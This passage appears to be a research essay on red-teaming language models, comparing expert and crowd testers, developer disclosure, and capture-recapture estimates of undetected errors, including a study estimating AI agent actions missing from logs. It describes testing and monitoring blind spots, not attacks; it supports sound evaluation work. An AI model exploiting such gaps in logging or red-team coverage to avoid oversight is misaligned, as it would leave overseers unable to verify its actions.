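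Belonging to the group made no significant difference to how well people attacked the model. That result seems unlikely to carry over fully to technical subjects. Most people know the common stereotypes about groups they don't belong to, but someone who has never heard of blade-vortex interaction noise won't think to ask about it. Specialists probably need to ask at least some of the questions themselves, even if generalists can produce many of the conversations that specialists judge.

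Weidinger and colleagues also gave each red teamer a structured assignment. Software randomly combined a rule to target, an attack intensity, a kind of use to imitate and, where relevant, a demographic group, but participants chose their own topics. The random assignment spread the attacks fairly evenly over the demographic groups. The conversations were no more tightly clustered than those from two earlier exercises with open-ended instructions, which had drifted towards malicious requests and personal data.

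A developer looking for errors that only specialists can detect could build each assignment from a subfield, a type of user and a level of stakes, such as "paediatrics, a parent, dosing". But Weidinger and colleagues warn that rigid instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their knowledge, and suggest offering the assignments as starting points.

### Recent evidence on experts and crowds

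Direct comparisons of expert and crowd red teams on the same model are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026, so the recent evidence is mostly indirect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* reports that people judging harm gave very different ratings to prompts that differed only in wording, with swings of 100 points on identical dangerous content. The paper argues that raters asked about nuclear reactors or software vulnerabilities may not know enough to form a real opinion, and so respond to the wording. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that experts would have been more consistent.

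The public can still find problems that experts miss. *Reality Check (2025)* recommends public red teaming as a complement to expert teams because it widens the range of risks tested. The coverage model supports this when members of the public know different things. A crowd that includes a beekeeper, a notary and a dialysis nurse covers more than an equally large crowd of computer science students.

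How a team combines its finds also matters. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back (2026)* describes teams of language models that performed substantially worse than their best member, even after the researchers told them which member was the expert. Human teams in earlier studies matched their expert once they knew who it was, so people may not share this weakness. Still, a red team can avoid the problem by sending every find to an adjudicator instead of voting.

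### What developers do and disclose

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chooses which fields to test and who tests them. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they know the model's early test results and where its abilities are likely to have grown. They also consider earlier problems and expected uses. Outside experts can then narrow or broaden the areas to test. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

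For medicine and law, two of its suggested test areas, the paper proposes asking whether the model has become overconfident or invents more citations. Those are sensible questions, but any careful reader with a search engine can check whether a citation exists. A specialist adds more by noticing when a real citation doesn't support the claim.

OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023), an open call for outside experts that has since closed, listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics. OpenAI looked for demonstrated expertise, varied backgrounds, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical ability or experience with AI. It paid members for their work on projects.

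The commitment could be as little as five to ten hours a year. At four minutes per answer, the speed of the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study, a specialist could read about 75 answers in five hours. That may be plenty for someone who goes straight to a suspected weakness, but it can't cover a whole field such as healthcare.

By September 2026, automated testing had taken over much of the adversarial work, but someone still had to recognise an error that only specialists can detect. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes tests using its own attacker models and external testing with the security company Gray Swan. The card opens with the seven points OpenAI considers most important for the model's safety, covering areas such as cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring. None concerns factual mistakes in specialised subjects, although the card also reports results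 on HealthBench.

Ahmad and colleagues expect this to become harder. As models reason about more advanced subjects, people will need more knowledge to judge the risk of an output correctly. Red teaming also takes a lot of time and money, and its findings can go out of date when the developer updates the model.

Smaller teams may have no outside specialists. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice (2026)*, none of the 22 participants reported working with experts from outside computer science when red teaming language models, though one said that classifying harms often requires domain expertise. A practitioner in *Organization Matters (2025)* wanted experts from many fields to contribute problems and starter datasets for automated tools. Such contributions could make good use of a few hours of expert time, because software can produce many variations on one pharmacist's question.

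Readers outside the company often can't tell how thorough an exercise was. Ahmad and colleagues say developers may choose to disclose the model version, the categories tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples. Members of OpenAI's network work under non-disclosure agreements, although the company has published many red-team findings. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, which lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some teams published their full instructions, and others withheld them to prevent misuse. Some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

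A statement that "experts in biology tested the model" could mean that one geneticist spent an afternoon on it or that twenty people spent two weeks. To judge coverage, a reader would need to know how many testers came from each subfield, how many hours they worked, what instructions they were given and what qualifications the people judging the answers had. Publishing these facts would reveal little that could help someone misuse the model.

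### Fields that nobody chose

Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever designs an exercise decides which risks it covers, because the instructions limit which harms it can find. The choice of people also limits what it can find. If nobody on the team knows probate law and no instruction mentions it, the exercise will almost certainly find no errors there, however long it lasts.

User reports can show where a red team isn't looking. Weidinger and colleagues compared their own exercise and the two earlier ones with real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations were in a cluster on advice and recommendations, and 13% were in one on images and software. In every red-team dataset, the first cluster made up at most 1.3% of conversations and the second at most 0.3%. Some of this difference was deliberate, since the red teams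 were looking for safety failures and users complain about all sorts of things.

Users can report only the errors they notice, and a patient who is told a plausible but wrong dose has no reason to complain. Developers could get more from reports by inviting users to state their occupation and having specialists first review complaints from people in the relevant field. For example, one report from a dialysis nurse about a dialysis answer may deserve more attention than fifty complaints about tone.

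*Open calls* reach people the developer wouldn't have thought to invite. OpenAI said its list of 26 fields was incomplete, so an acoustician could have applied. But open calls attract people who already follow AI and have time to spare. "Healthcare" is also a single field on such a list, though a psychiatrist may not recognise an error about dialysis.

The developer can also reserve some places on the red team for specialists in fields drawn at random from a list of everything people ask the model about. Suppose the list has 200 subfields, and five of them contain serious errors that nobody suspects. Drawing three subfields at random gives a 7% chance of including at least one of the five. If the developer draws three new subfields for each of ten exercises, without repeats, the chance rises to 56%. This is slow, but it gives every subfield on the list some chance of selection, including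 those the developer's staff might otherwise overlook.

### Estimating how many errors remain

When two people search the same material, the overlap between their lists of errors gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

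Suppose reviewers A and B independently read the same set of answers. A finds 20 errors, B finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B's sensitivity seems to be about 50%. If B's 15 errors are half of the total, there are 30. A formula by Chapman makes a small correction for low counts. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

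**(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (21 × 16)/11 − 1 ≈ 29.5**

The reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, which leaves about 4.5 of the estimated 29.5 unfound. The standard error is about 3.4, so the 95% interval for the total runs from 25 (the number already found) to about 36.

Both reviewers need to have read the same answers. Red-team members who hold separate conversations can't find the individual errors in each other's, so their lists will hardly overlap, however skilled the members are. One solution is to pool the conversations and have two people judge all of them separately. Another is to count kinds of failure, such as "confuses these two drugs", provided both people had the same chance to look for each kind.

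### What makes the estimate wrong

The formula assumes that every error on the lists is real, that the reviewers work independently, and that all errors are about equally easy to find. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Found by A, by B and by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 20, 15, 10 | 29.5 | 30 |
| Another 20 errors exist that neither reviewer can see | 20, 15, 10 | 29.5 | 50 |
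| Both reviewers catch 80% of 30 easy errors and 20% of 30 hard ones | 30, 30, 20 | 45 | 60 |
| A is a chemist and B a lawyer, with 30 errors in each field | 27, 27, 5 | 130 | 60 |
| Five errors that only A found are false alarms | 20, 15, 10 | 29.5 | about 22 |
| Nobody notices that two of the shared finds match | 20, 15, 8 | 36 | 30 |

The estimate covers only errors that these reviewers could have found. Errors that neither can detect won't be on either list, so the estimate would be the same whether there were 20 of them or 2,000. If A and B are generalists, the estimated 4.5 remaining errors don't include any that only a specialist could detect.

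*Shared difficulty* has a similar but milder effect. In the third row, both reviewers mostly find the easy errors, so their lists overlap heavily. Together they find 40 errors, and the formula estimates that five remain, when there are actually 20. Two AI reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to make the same points.

When reviewers have different specialties, the formula instead overestimates how many errors remain. In the fourth row, each reviewer catches 80% of the errors in their own field and 10% of those in the other's, so their lists hardly overlap, which raises the estimate. A mixed team is good for finding errors but bad for estimating how many are left. An auditor who wants both can assign two reviewers to each field and apply the formula to each field separately. Two chemists who each independently catch 80% of the 30 chemistry errors would find 24 each, with about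 19 in common, giving an estimate of 30 in total.

False alarms raise the estimate because a second reviewer rarely makes the same mistake, so an adjudicator should remove them before the count. The adjudicator also has to decide which findings describe the same error. If A writes "wrong dose" and B writes "ignores kidney function" about the same sentence, they may have found one error or two.

### Tests against a known total

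Software engineers have applied the method to inspections, in which several people read a design or requirements document and list its defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces this use to a 1992 paper by Eick and colleagues on 13 review sessions. Nobody knew the true number of defects in those documents, so the sessions could not show whether the estimates were right. Briand and colleagues later used two experiments in which 25 professionals inspected four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Most research on inspections has had to rely on small datasets like these.

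Takamatsu and colleagues had a far larger one. They were studying how parts of an enormous computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis use one another, and had a complete list of 88,003 such uses in a sample of files. For uses between files, they combined that list with the results of a simple text search that had 81.8% precision, and the estimate was 1.22 times too high. This follows from the algebra, because when one list is complete and correct, the estimate exceeds the truth by a factor of 1 divided by the other list's precision, and 1/0.818 is 1.22. The test therefore confirms how false finds inflate the estimate, but it can't show the effect of shared blind spots because the complete list had none.

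The most informative recent test used computer logs instead of reviewers. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tried to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when every log was missing some. A separate program kept the true count. Two of the three records used for the estimate were ordinary activity logs, and Theodoro repeatedly interrupted both at the same time. The third was the system's final state, which shows what the agents had changed.

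With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the data. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.) With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The logs tended to lose the same actions, so comparing them revealed little about the actions missing from both. The third record helped because it lost actions for different reasons.

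Two generalists, much like the two activity logs, are likely to miss things for the same reasons. A useful second list would come from someone whose misses have different causes, such as a specialist, or from real-world outcomes, such as prescriptions that pharmacists refused to fill. But a very different source can also make the formula err in the other direction, as happened with the chemist and the lawyer.

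In simulations on recorded sessions, Theodoro also found that the method can fail without visible signs. In one simulation, the logs were somewhat more likely to lose actions that the final state couldn't show. The intervals hardly widened, but the share that contained the true count fell to 18.7%. When the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, that share fell to 55.9%. Reviewers could produce a similar pattern if they all skimmed the same long appendix.

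An auditor can't detect these failures from the estimate alone. Theodoro cites work showing that the total can't be determined without an assumption that the data can't test. With three or more lists, an auditor can allow for some dependence between pairs of reviewers, but must still make an assumption about the errors that everyone missed. The method can also be too imprecise to help. Theodoro mentions that when it was applied to AI judges looking for mislabelled data, the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count of the errors found.

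A high estimate is therefore more useful than a low one. Suppose two chemists have read the same chemistry answers, and an adjudicator has checked and matched the errors they reported. A high estimate of the errors remaining is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that they can stop.

A third reviewer with different training can test a low estimate. In the original example, an estimated 4.5 of the 29.5 errors were unseen, or about 15%. If a specialist reads the same answers and finds eight errors, about one of them should be new. If seven are new, the specialist has found more unseen errors than the formula estimated. If all the errors were equally easy to find, this would happen less than once in a thousand times, even with a true total of 36, the top of the interval. The most likely explanation would be that there is a kind of error A and B can't see, and the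 next place on the team should go to someone else who can.
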